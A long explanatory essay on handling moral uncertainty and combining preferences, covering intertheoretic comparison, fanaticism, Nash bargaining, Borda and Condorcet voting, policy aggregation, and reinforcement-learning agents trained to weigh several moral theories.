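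Makins proposes using the decision-maker's desires to compare how much is at stake on different moral theories. In his example, a lottery winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which donating to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and helping relatives scores 10. He has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that prioritizes family, on which the charity scores 40 and the relatives 60. Expected choice-worthiness is 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives, so the less likely theory determines the choice. Makins would instead ask how much the winner would want each outcome, supposing that each theory were true.

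Suppose the winner still cares about his relatives whatever morality requires. Supposing the impartial theory is true, he wants the charity to get the money with strength 60 and wants to help his relatives with strength 50. Supposing the other theory is true, the strengths are 20 and 70. The charity then scores 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36, and the relatives score 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62. All four strengths come from one person's preferences, so they share a unit. The method also works for moral codes that contain no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, because the winner can still say how much he would want to obey them.

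This is probably the simplest way to get a value of k, but it changes what k measures. If someone would care little about distant strangers even if the impartial theory were true, that theory gets little influence, however serious its demands. MacAskill and colleagues object similarly to measuring stakes by how strongly a person is disposed to blame others, because personality and mood affect the answer. Makins accepts that rational people balance moral commitments against their own interests, so the objection is weaker if the question is what it would be rational for the winner to do, and stronger if the question is how much morality puts at stake. A committee would also need to compare its members' desires before combining them, which brings back the problem of comparing people.

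### Fanaticism

Even with a reliable comparison, a theory that hardly anyone believes can determine every choice. Suppose someone is unsure whether to count only people who already exist or everyone who will ever live, as total utilitarianism does. If existing people have the same value on both theories, far more is at stake on total utilitarianism, because trillions of people may live in the future. A policy that makes each of 7 billion existing people one unit worse off and each of 10 trillion future people one unit better off has higher expected choice-worthiness than doing nothing if the credence in total utilitarianism is above about 0.07%.

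Absolute prohibitions are an extreme case. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. On utilitarianism, saving the lives might have a value of 10 and the lie a value of −0.1. On an absolutist theory, no benefit can justify a lie. We might represent this by giving lying an infinitely negative value.

| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Absolutism (credence 0.01) | Expected choice-worthiness |
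|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 9.9 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Don't lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doug has to tell the truth, however small his credence in absolutism. Ross considered accepting this result, and also suggested that it is irrational to have more than an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. If Doug gave absolutism no credence, no evidence could change his mind, even if every thoughtful person he knew became an absolutist. If he instead accepts the result, he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting ten people die is absolutely wrong, and some in theories on which each option is infinitely right. The expected choice-worthiness of every option is then undefined, so the rule gives him no usable advice.

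The usual remedy is to set upper and lower limits on choice-worthiness. This keeps the stakes finite, but a decision can then depend on how much good or bad the past already contains. If the world is close to the upper limit, for instance, saving another million lives hardly matters. MacAskill and colleagues mainly respond that fanaticism isn't specific to moral uncertainty. A small chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven creates the same problem for ordinary decision theory, and they expect the same solution to work in both cases. This is a reasonable defence of treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, but nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution, so Doug still has no general rule to follow.

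They also suggest comparing absolutism with utilitarianism by assuming that lying is equally bad on both theories, whereas so far we have assumed that saving a life is equally good on both. If the lie scores -1 on this scale, saving ten lives scores 100 on utilitarianism, for a net gain of 99. On absolutism, saving lives only breaks ties between options that involve equally many lies. To represent this, we give each option a pair of numbers and look at the second number only when the first numbers tie. Telling the truth scores (0, 0) on every theory, so only the scores for lying differ.

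| Theory | Score for lying |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, if saving lives has the same value on both theories | (0, 9.9) |
| Utilitarianism, if lying has the same value on both theories | (99, 0) |
| Absolutism | (−1, 10) |

If Doug is unsure which comparison is right, he should lie as long as his credence in the second version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. This is the intuitive answer, but it comes from the same mechanism that caused the problem, because a small credence in a comparison that MacAskill and colleagues find less natural now outweighs every ordinary consideration. They also note that these pairs may not fit their universal scale, on which choice-worthiness has only one dimension.

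Someone who is certain that absolute prohibitions exist, but unsure what they cover, may not need to multiply anything by infinity. Tarsney describes David, who treats an act as forbidden if he thinks it more likely than not that it violates a prohibition. David could extend this rule to his moral doubts. If he is 70% confident that the ban on lying covers misleading statements, and 60% confident that a particular statement would mislead, the chance that it violates the ban is 42%, assuming the two questions are independent, so he may make the statement. Tarsney concedes that the rule faces serious objections. An obvious one is that it would permit a 49% risk of killing an innocent person. The rule also doesn't help Doug, who mostly believes a theory with no absolute prohibitions.

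### Theories without precise measures

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that an absolutist theory, like the Kantian view of lying described earlier, may give only a ranking of options. For such theories, they use a voting rule that needs only rankings.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether any credible moral theory merely ranks options from best to worst. Such a theory could rank donating 5,000 dollars to a malaria charity above donating 4,999 dollars, and both above bombing a school. But it could not show that the gap between the two donations is tiny while the gap between either donation and the bombing is enormous. A more plausible theory would include some information about the size of the gaps between options, without assigning an exact number to every option.

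The paper represents such a theory by a set of choice-worthiness functions instead of one. The theory assigns no exact number, just as Chile has no single latitude, so the set doesn't express uncertainty about which number is true. If the comparison between the doctor's two theories is imprecise in this way, k covers a range, as it did in the rough comparisons between Ana and Ben. Option B wins if the range is 2 to 4, but a natural rule would permit either option if it is 1 to 4. If the theories only rank the two options, k covers every positive number, and hardly any option is ruled out unless another is at least as good on every theory and better on some. The paper takes this permissiveness as a sign that many supposedly ordinal theories contain more than a ranking.

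If two options are incomparable on one theory, they can also be incomparable overall, even for someone who has very little credence in that theory. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9999 in utilitarianism and 0.0001 in a theory on which wellbeing can never be compared between people. On the second theory, an option is better only if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. She can either save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. Saving the lives is worth a million units on utilitarianism and preventing the headache is worth 1, but on the other theory neither option is better.

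One approach is to fill in the missing comparisons in every possible way and recommend an option only if it comes out best every time. For a theory that few people find plausible and that has only 0.01% credence, some of these ways give saving the lives a value of 1 and preventing the headache a value of a trillion. Preventing the headache then has an expected choice-worthiness of about 100 million, against just under a million for saving the lives, so the method can't recommend saving a hundred people. Even such a small credence would leave almost every important decision unresolved.

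MacAskill and colleagues reply that if a theory contains no comparisons between people, we have no reason to assume it can be compared with utilitarianism either. They therefore fill in its missing values first, then use variance normalisation to put it on the same scale as utilitarianism. Even when the filled-in values favour the headache as strongly as possible, the difference in value between the two options is then about the same on both theories. Since her credence is 0.9999 in utilitarianism and 0.0001 in the other theory, she should save the hundred lives.

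## Bargaining and voting without a common scale

A designer who distrusts every common scale can instead ask which policy Ana and Ben would settle on if they had to agree. In 1950 John Nash showed how to answer this without comparing one person's gain with another's.

### Nash's solution

A bargaining problem consists of the utilities that the parties could get by agreement and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Nash looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

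- No other available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Changing the unit or zero of either party's utilities doesn't change the agreement.
- If the problem looks the same when the parties swap places, they gain equally.
- If some options disappear but the agreement is still available, the parties still choose it.

The last condition is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, like Arrow's, but Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and varies people's preferences. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. Among the agreements that leave neither party below the disagreement point d, it picks the option x with the highest product of gains:

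(u_Ana(x) − d_Ana) × (u_Ben(x) − d_Ben)

Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten still doesn't change which option has the highest product. Adding 100 to them now makes no difference either, because his disagreement utility also rises by 100 and his gains stay the same.

Suppose Ana and Ben can also agree on lotteries, and each gets 0 if bargaining fails. Policy B gives them 5 and 4, a product of 20. A lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise gives Ana 5 + 5p and Ben 4 − 4p, so the product is 20(1 − p²), which is highest when p is 0. Mixing in some of C also lowers the product, so Nash's rule picks B.

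Now suppose Ana could use another program on her own, a program worth 4 to her. The product becomes (1 + 5p)(4 − 4p), which is highest when p is 0.4, so Nash's rule picks a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B. Ana's expected utility rises from 5 to 7, and Ben's falls from 4 to 2.4.

This lottery also illustrates why the conditions lead to a product. Ana gains 3 and Ben gains 2.4, and the second condition lets us rescale both gains to 1. On the new scales, the gains from any lottery between A and B add up to 2, and no available agreement has a higher total. If Ana and Ben could also reach every other pair of gains totaling 2 or less, the problem would be symmetrical, so the first and third conditions would require a gain of 1 each. The lottery is still available without these imaginary agreements, so by the fourth condition Ana and Ben still choose it.

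### The judgement behind the disagreement point

Harsanyi's theorem lets us describe both results as maximising a weighted sum, with k = 1.25 in each case. But at that value every lottery between A and B has the same sum, 10, so the weights can't explain why Nash's rule picks B in one case and a lottery in the other. The difference comes entirely from what happens if bargaining fails.

A designer who uses Nash's rule does not have to judge whose gain is larger, but must judge what the disagreement point should be. If an employer provides the assistant, Ana and Ben may have no real way to walk away from the bargain. The designer could take the disagreement point to be no assistant, last month's policy, or an equal division of time, and each choice can lead to a different agreement.

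Using people's real alternatives favours those who can most easily do without an agreement. A tenant who could stay with relatives while the heating is off has a stronger bargaining position than Ben, who has nowhere else to go. It seems a housing association should instead favour tenants like Ben.

Using real alternatives as the disagreement point also rewards threats. Suppose Ana can lock Ben out of his files if they don't agree, which would leave him at −8 and do nothing for her. The product is now (5 + 5p)(12 − 4p), which is highest when p is 1, so Nash's rule gives Ana her favourite policy for certain, without her having to carry out the threat.

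### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

Nash's rule can also leave someone worse off because an option improved for them. In the earlier case where both get 0 if bargaining fails, raising policy A's value to Ben from 0 to 1 changes the rule's choice from B to a lottery with a one in six chance of A. Ben's expected utility then falls from 4 to 3.5.

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition with one that rules this out. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could get without leaving the other below the disagreement point. In the original case, Ana could gain at most 10 and Ben at most 5, and a lottery with a 23% chance of A gives each of them 62% of their maximum gain. Under this solution, improving A for Ben raises his expected utility from 3.08 to 3.18.

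| If bargaining fails | Disagreement point (Ana, Ben) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything | (0, 0) | B | 23% A, 77% B |
| Ana uses another program | (4, 0) | 40% A, 60% B | 44% A, 56% B |
| Ana locks Ben out of his files | (0, −8) | A | 52% A, 48% B |

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is less sensitive to the threat, but its outcome depends on what each person could get in the best case. Suppose the assistant has two free hours, Ana has enough work for both, and Ben has enough for one. Nash's rule gives them an hour each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives Ana an hour and 20 minutes and Ben 40 minutes, because Ana could use twice as much time as Ben.

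### Sums and products in an experiment

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the compromise picked by adding each group's benefits or by multiplying them. They asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. In one example, the first proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $51 for one group and $1 for each of the others. The second cuts it by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the others, and the third cuts it by $51 for everyone. The second proposal has the highest sum, and the third has the highest product.

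Each of four conditions had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers to cases in which maximizing the sum and maximizing the product led to different choices. Participants in three of the conditions saw charts that showed the sums as areas, the products as volumes, or both. Between 67% and 76% of their answers matched the product, and 11% to 18% matched the sum. Among participants who saw only numbers, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. Participants also preferred the product to maximin and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

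The results with numbers alone are weaker evidence than they look. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, participants without charts chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, so many of them probably found the numbers hard to compare.

The experiment also provides little evidence about avoiding comparisons between people, because every outcome was in a shared unit, such as dollars or minutes. Maximising a product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms, so someone who adds up utilities and thinks each extra dollar matters less than the last could also choose the third proposal. The study does suggest that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. But Moore and colleagues fixed the disagreement point in advance, so we can't learn from the study which disagreement point people would consider fair.

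GPT-4, the best of several language models tested on the same cases, matched the product even more often than people did when the rules disagreed. But in three of the four conditions in one of the two sets of scenarios, it did no better than chance at picking a proposal that both rules favoured.

### A parliament of moral theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied bargaining to moral uncertainty by imagining a parliament whose delegates represent moral theories, an idea Newberry and Ord later developed. In Bostrom's version, the delegates negotiate as though a lottery will settle each vote, with an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Because they expect a lottery, delegates for a theory with many seats have a reason to bargain with delegates for a theory with few, instead of outvoting them. Newberry and Ord favour actually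 holding the lottery.

Like broad scaling, a parliament can account for how much one decision matters relative to another under each theory. Suppose a spending decision matters more than a disputed promise under the outcome theory, and less under the promise theory. The theories' delegates can trade votes so that each theory prevails on the decision that matters more under it. This doesn't require a common unit, because each comparison is made within a single theory.

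Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have worked out a more formal account of bargaining between theories. Credences can be used as exponents in Nash's formula, so that gains count for more under more credible theories. If the credence is 0.8 in the outcome theory and 0.2 in the promise theory, and both get 0 if bargaining fails, the formula gives a 60% chance of policy A and a 40% chance of B. Multiplying the promise theory's numbers by a million changes nothing, so an improbable theory can't dominate a decision just because its stakes are huge. But this also holds when the stakes really are huge and we have good reason to compare them. According to Moore and colleagues, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to the Nash product's conservatism and prefer the sum.

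It is also unclear what a theory's disagreement point could be. Ana can use another program if she and Ben fail to agree, but a theory can't do anything on its own. With equal credences in the two theories, there are several candidates:

- Each theory gets its worst option. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), and Nash's rule picks B.
- A coin toss decides which theory to follow. The disagreement point is then (5, 2.5), and the rule picks a 19% chance of A and an 81% chance of B.
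- The developer does nothing. The theories already have verdicts on doing nothing, though, and the promise theory may count it as breaking the promise.

A developer with unequal credences in the two theories could also fall back on the more credible one if bargaining fails. If that is the outcome theory, the disagreement point is A. Any agreement that is better than A by the promise theory would be worse by the outcome theory, so bargaining changes nothing. Neither theory specifies which of these disagreement points to use.

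### Hostile preferences

People can gain by wishing others ill even when the baseline is harmless. Suppose ten employees must divide twenty hours of an assistant's time, and nobody gets any if they fail to agree. Nine of them get 1 unit of utility from each hour they receive. The tenth does too, but also loses 1 for every hour a colleague gets. Dividing the time equally would leave him at 2 − 18 = −16, so he would prefer no agreement. Nash's rule gives him eleven hours and each colleague one.

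Thomas Cederborg found a more serious case of this in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI should act on people's idealised wishes. One version gives each person a delegate and uses Bostrom's rules to decide what a powerful AI should do. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* argues that these rules give extra influence to people who want to hurt others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who first proposed CEV, has accepted the objection and illustrates it with a population in which 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else.

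Suppose an ordinary person values a good future at 1, getting nothing at 0, and the hell at −100. If bargaining fails, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. An ordinary person then expects 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the world's resources in return for leaving everybody else alone. A rule against bluffing wouldn't help, because they sincerely want the hell. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a baseline.

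Cederborg also observes that the negotiation rules contain an implicit measure of how strongly different people care. The rules never add up two people's utilities, but they still determine who has to concede, and the people who want to inflict the most harm do best.

One commenter replied that true fanatics are rare and that probably nobody would still want eternal torture after careful reflection. The designers could also exclude fanatics, though the commenter worried that excluding people would make it harder to agree on what the AI should do. Cederborg answered that even without religious fanatics, the rules would favor whoever in the group was most determined to hurt others. I think he is right about the rules, but the damage would depend on how many such people there are and how much harm they want.

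Cederborg has since argued for the more general requirement that everyone should have meaningful influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. An AI that takes its goals from billions of people may adopt preferences about Steve, an ordinary person, without giving him any such influence. Steve then has no particular reason to expect the AI to help rather than hurt him. Cederborg regards the requirement as necessary but far from sufficient.

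A stricter protection would let the AI do only what leaves nobody worse off, by their own standards, than they would be with no AI. This rules out the hell, but it may rule out everything else too. If one person thinks any AI that fails to punish heretics is worse than no AI, and one heretic objects to being punished, no action passes the test. To avoid this, the designers would have to ignore some preferences, and they would need a moral view about which ones.

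### Voting with rankings

Voting doesn't need a disagreement point, so nobody can gain by making disagreement worse. It also works for theories that only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues use the example of Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent, while a crowd outside wants him convicted. She can find him guilty (A), order a retrial (B) or find him innocent (C). If she finds him innocent, the crowd will riot and kill several people.

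| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | A, B, C |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | B, C, A |
| A deontological theory, based on duties | 31% | C, B, A |

My Favourite Theory is the rule that one should follow the theory one finds most credible. Under this rule, Julia should convict an innocent man (option A), even though she thinks it 65% likely that this is the worst option. The Borda rule counts the options each theory ranks below a given option, multiplies each count by the percentage credence in that theory, and adds the results. A gets 35 × 2 = 70 points, a retrial (B) gets 35 + 34 × 2 + 31 = 134, and C gets 34 + 31 × 2 = 96. Julia should therefore order the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

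Option B would also beat each of the others in a pairwise vote. Voting theorists often favour Condorcet methods, which choose such an option whenever there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because increasing one's credence in a theory can change the result to one that is worse according to that theory. They show this with an example of five theories about a military decision.

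| Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
| 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

One Condorcet method chooses the option whose largest pairwise defeat is smallest. It picks D before the change and B afterwards, even though the only theory that has become more credible ranks D above B. The Borda rule switches from A to D, which that theory ranks above A. Every Condorcet method has this problem in some cases. Condorcet methods are relatively hard for voters to manipulate, but this is not an advantage when moral theories take the place of voters.

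One weakness of the Borda rule is that a trivial change to the list of options can reverse the decision. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.6 prefers A to B, and one with a credence of 0.4 prefers B to A, so A wins. If we list B in two versions, and both theories slightly prefer the first version, A gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points and the first version of B gets 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4, so the first version of B wins.

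The Borda rule also discards the size of the gaps between options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two equally credible theories. The first gives A, B and C scores of 10, 9 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 90 and 100. The Borda rule results in a three-way tie, although B is 90% of the way from worst to best on both theories. The result would be the same if B were only 10% of the way up on both. Ana's and Ben's three policies also tie, because their rankings are opposite.

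### Ranking a policy against all possible policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, recover some of this information by ranking each policy against every policy an AI system could follow, including those that leave some actions to chance. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the system takes each action in each situation, so the possible policies fill a region of space. A policy's score for a person is the fraction of this region's volume made up of policies the person likes less.

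For Ana and Ben, the region contains every lottery over A, B and C, and can be drawn as a triangle with one policy at each corner. Ana prefers B to half of these lotteries, and Ben prefers B to 80% of them. These shares depend only on which lotteries each person prefers, so they need no common unit. If we add the shares, as in a Borda count, B scores 1.3, A and C score 1 each, and no lottery beats B.

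Alamdari and colleagues also propose a max-quantile rule, which maximizes the lowest share. It picks a lottery with a 12% chance of A and an 88% chance of B, which Ana and Ben each prefer to about 62% of all lotteries. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy is at least as good for each person as 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies, however many people there are and whatever they want. This is the highest share that can be guaranteed in every case.

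Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated system that can check one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents. Each person cares about certain warehouses, and they multiplied each person's penalties for accidents by a random factor. The table gives averages over ten simulated settings. The Gini index is 0 when everyone does equally well, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's results after scaling each result from 0 to 1.

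| Rule | Gini index, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini index, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

When five people each cared about a different warehouse, maximising the sum meant almost ignoring one person. But the test favours the ranking rules, because Alamdari and colleagues summed the randomly multiplied numbers and then judged the results after range normalisation. They did not also test a sum of normalised numbers. If the larger penalties reflected greater harm to some people, a rule that ignored the size of the penalties would protect the wrong warehouses.

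The shares also depend on how we describe the policies. If we list policy A twice, the share of lotteries that Ana likes less than B falls from 50% to 25%, while the share that Ben likes less than B rises from 80% to 96%. The max-quantile rule then gives A a higher probability, although neither person's preferences have changed. Alamdari and colleagues say that the method will need better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, situations and actions. They also expect that people could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, though this would be harder if the system inferred preferences from behaviour.

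## Training an artificial agent to weigh several moral theories

The rules for combining theories start from a finished table of scores. An artificial agent acting in the world needs a way to produce those scores, usually through reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to maximize the total reward. To train it on a moral theory, a designer writes a reward function that gives higher numbers to whatever the theory favours.

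Utilitarianism fits this format well because it is already a theory about maximising something, but theories that forbid actions outright are harder to fit. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) notes that duty-based theories need limits that hold whatever the consequences, which a weighted sum doesn't provide. Suppose a reward function subtracts 1 for each person harmed and 100 for each lie. The agent will lie whenever a lie protects more than 100 people, so the penalty discourages lying without forbidding it. A larger penalty only raises that threshold, and an infinite one leads to the fanaticism discussed earlier.

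*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that rewards can express a moral theory only if it can be restated in terms of consequences. Philosophers disagree about whether every theory can be. The label "deontological" can therefore mislead in this field. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a review, applies the label even to systems that maximise a utility function derived from social norms.

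### Trolley problems on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) describe their work as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning. Their agents move around small grids while a runaway trolley heads for a group of 1 to 10 people. In the simplest grid, an agent can reach a switch that diverts the trolley towards one bystander.

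The utilitarian theory subtracts 1 for each person harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it gives −1 to flipping the switch and 0 to doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman mapped what the trained agent did at 300 splits of credence between the two theories and 300 values of X.

The simplest method is to weight each theory's rewards by its credence and add them up, but the result depends on the arbitrary unit each theory uses. At equal credences, the agent should flip the switch if X is above 2. If the deontological theory gives flipping the switch −10 instead of −1, X has to be above 11. X never gets that high, so the agent never flips the switch. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its rewards.

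### Nash voting

One of their methods trains a separate voter, a small neural network, for each theory. Every voter gets the same budget for an episode, which is one run from start to finish. At each step, the voters cast votes of any size for or against each action, and larger votes use more of the budget. The system multiplies each voter's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each voter learns to maximize choice-worthiness under its own theory, given how the others vote. The method is called Nash voting because it aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter could do better by changing only its own votes. It doesn't use Nash's bargaining rule.

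In the simplest grid, the theory with more credence always won, however large X was. With a credence of 0.51 in the deontological theory, the agent would let the trolley hit ten people rather than divert it towards one. Each voter has only one decision to influence, so it uses its whole budget even if its theory rates one action only slightly better. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode, the voters saved some of their budget if little was at stake in the first, and the agent became somewhat more sensitive to X.

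Another grid adds a compromise between pushing a large man in front of the trolley and doing nothing. The agent can flip a switch that sends the trolley towards two people.

| | Push the man | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is 10, flipping the switch is nearly as good as pushing the man under the utilitarian theory, and much better under the deontological one. With Nash voting, the agent never flipped the switch, apart from minor glitches in training. It pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had more credence. It sometimes compromised when the voters had trained without knowing which theory they would face, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem.

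### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's other method rules out tactics. The agent estimates how good each action is according to each theory, and the method normalises these estimates by their variance before weighting them by credence. The variance is averaged over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory can have more influence in situations where more is at stake according to that theory. In the experiments, the agent flipped the switch more readily as X rose, and it chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close.

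The method fails when the agent gains an option that no theory favours. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory. The agent never took this action, but in many cases it stopped flipping the switch in the simplest trolley problem.

A simplified calculation shows why. If we treat each episode as a single choice, with every X from 1 to 10 equally likely, the standard deviations are about 2.6 for the utilitarian theory and 0.5 for the deontological one. At equal credences, the agent flips the switch if X is above 6.2. Doomsday raises the standard deviations to about 140 and 4.5, which shrinks the utilitarian theory's influence far more than the deontological theory's. The agent would then flip the switch only if X were above 32.

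Deleting doomsday from the list would solve this case, because both theories rank it last. But the designer would have to put it back if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured it. Doomsday caused no problem under Nash voting, so each method avoids a failure of the other. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, because of Arrow's theorem, that no method avoids all such failures.

The experiments were small. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each agent only once, and some agents never settled into stable behaviour. For those, the researchers usually presented the map they judged most representative. We can derive the failures from the rules themselves, so these limitations cast less doubt on the failures than on whether the methods would work in a realistic setting.

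### Problems that arise over many steps

Philosophers usually discuss one choice at a time, between options whose outcomes are settled. A learning agent instead chooses small actions whose value depends on its later actions, which in turn depend on every theory it is weighing.

In one grid, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Q-learning, a standard learning method, estimates an action's value on the assumption that the best action will follow. When it is applied to the utilitarian theory alone, the lie gets a high value because the best next action under that theory is to push the man. The agent therefore lies, but the deontological theory prevails at the next step and the agent does not push him. This is worse under both theories than some other available course of action. Ecoffet and Lehman largely solved this problem by estimating each action's value from what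 the agent will actually do under the combined policy.

Variance voting can also cycle, because the variances depend on which situations the agent meets, which depend on its choices, which depend on the variances. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, two equally credible theories recommend different first actions. Choosing the first theory's recommended action leads to a situation that raises that theory's variance more than the other's. This slightly reduces the first theory's influence, so the agent switches to the second theory's recommended action. That raises the second theory's variance more, so the agent switches back. The agent never settles unless it can choose at random between the two actions.

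Choosing between theories at random becomes dangerous with repetition, though. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.001 in a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever. If the agent picks a theory at every step, with probabilities equal to its credences, it has a 63% chance of picking this one at least once in 1,000 steps.

### Keeping prohibitions out of the sum

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) represents a prohibition as true or false instead of giving it a numerical penalty. In its main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. If he waits for his next delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 30% chance that one of them dies and a 10% chance that both do. If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected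 score of −8.4 and stealing has one of −5. For an absolute ban on stealing, the method records only whether a plan has any chance of breaking the law.

Kolker and colleagues rank theories instead of giving them credences. Hal steals if the utilitarian theory ranks above the ban, and waits if the ban ranks higher. If they rank equally, the planner checks, for each possible outcome, whether another plan led to something better on either theory and was expected to. It then adds up the probability of such regret across the theories and picks the plan with the lowest total.

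If Hal's only plans are to steal now or wait for the delivery, stealing scores 1, because it breaks the law whatever happens. Waiting scores 0.84, the chance that he dies. The lower score is better, so under this method he should wait, even if his chance of dying were 99%. The method never adds thefts to deaths, but it still compares them, because it gives regret about a theft the same weight as regret about a death.

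The ban has less influence when the theft might not happen. In a larger version, Hal may die or be caught before he takes anything. When Kolker and colleagues ranked the ban equally with one theory that values Hal's life and another that values Carla's, the planner still chose a plan that could involve stealing, with the same expected harm to Hal and Carla as without the ban.

### Credences that change with the circumstances

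Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a theory's weight should depend on how well an agent can apply it in the circumstances. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot has time to save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. The insulin would save more lives if the blockade continues, but the robot lacks the computing power to predict this reliably. It can apply a rule to save people in immediate danger without making that prediction.

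Their method therefore gives each theory a separate credence for each option. It multiplies the original credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the results for each option so that they add up to 1.

In one example, the robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges every act by its consequences. It has a credence of 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which uses a rule where one applies and otherwise calculates consequences. All calculations have a reliability of 0.1, and the rule about saving the patient has a reliability of 1. For the insulin, both credences are multiplied by 0.1, so rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. For the patient, they become 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87.

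| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Value on act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Value on two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credence in act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted credence in two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Expected choice-worthiness, original credences | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected choice-worthiness, adjusted credences | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer saving the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, each department at Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In the robot's case, most of the patient's score comes from the theory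 with the higher numbers. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and conclude that a rule that accounts for context need not choose the option every theory prefers.

I think the example counts against the method. Admission rates at different departments share a zero and a unit, but the two theories' numbers may not. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values makes them 1 and 0 without changing the theory's preferences. Saving the insulin then scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0, so the robot's choice changes. The choice of zero makes no difference when each theory has a single credence. If a theory's credence differs between options, we have to compare levels across theories as well as units.

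The robot's uncertainty about the blockade also seems to be factual, which utilitarianism can already handle. If there is a 10% chance that the blockade will continue, and the insulin would save 20 people if it does, then saving the insulin saves two lives in expectation, compared with one for saving the patient.

Szabo and Modgil have a better case for adjusting credences when a rule applies to a situation that the people who wrote it didn't foresee, such as an ambulance that needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned. An agent could then reduce its credence in the theory that contains the rule and use the same reduced credence to evaluate every option. A weighted sum would still never reject an option that all the theories prefer.

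### Probability of truth and share of the public

Szabo and Modgil use credences to represent the share of a population that endorses each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking credences from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. The designer's beliefs estimate how likely a theory is to be true, while a survey measures how many people hold it.

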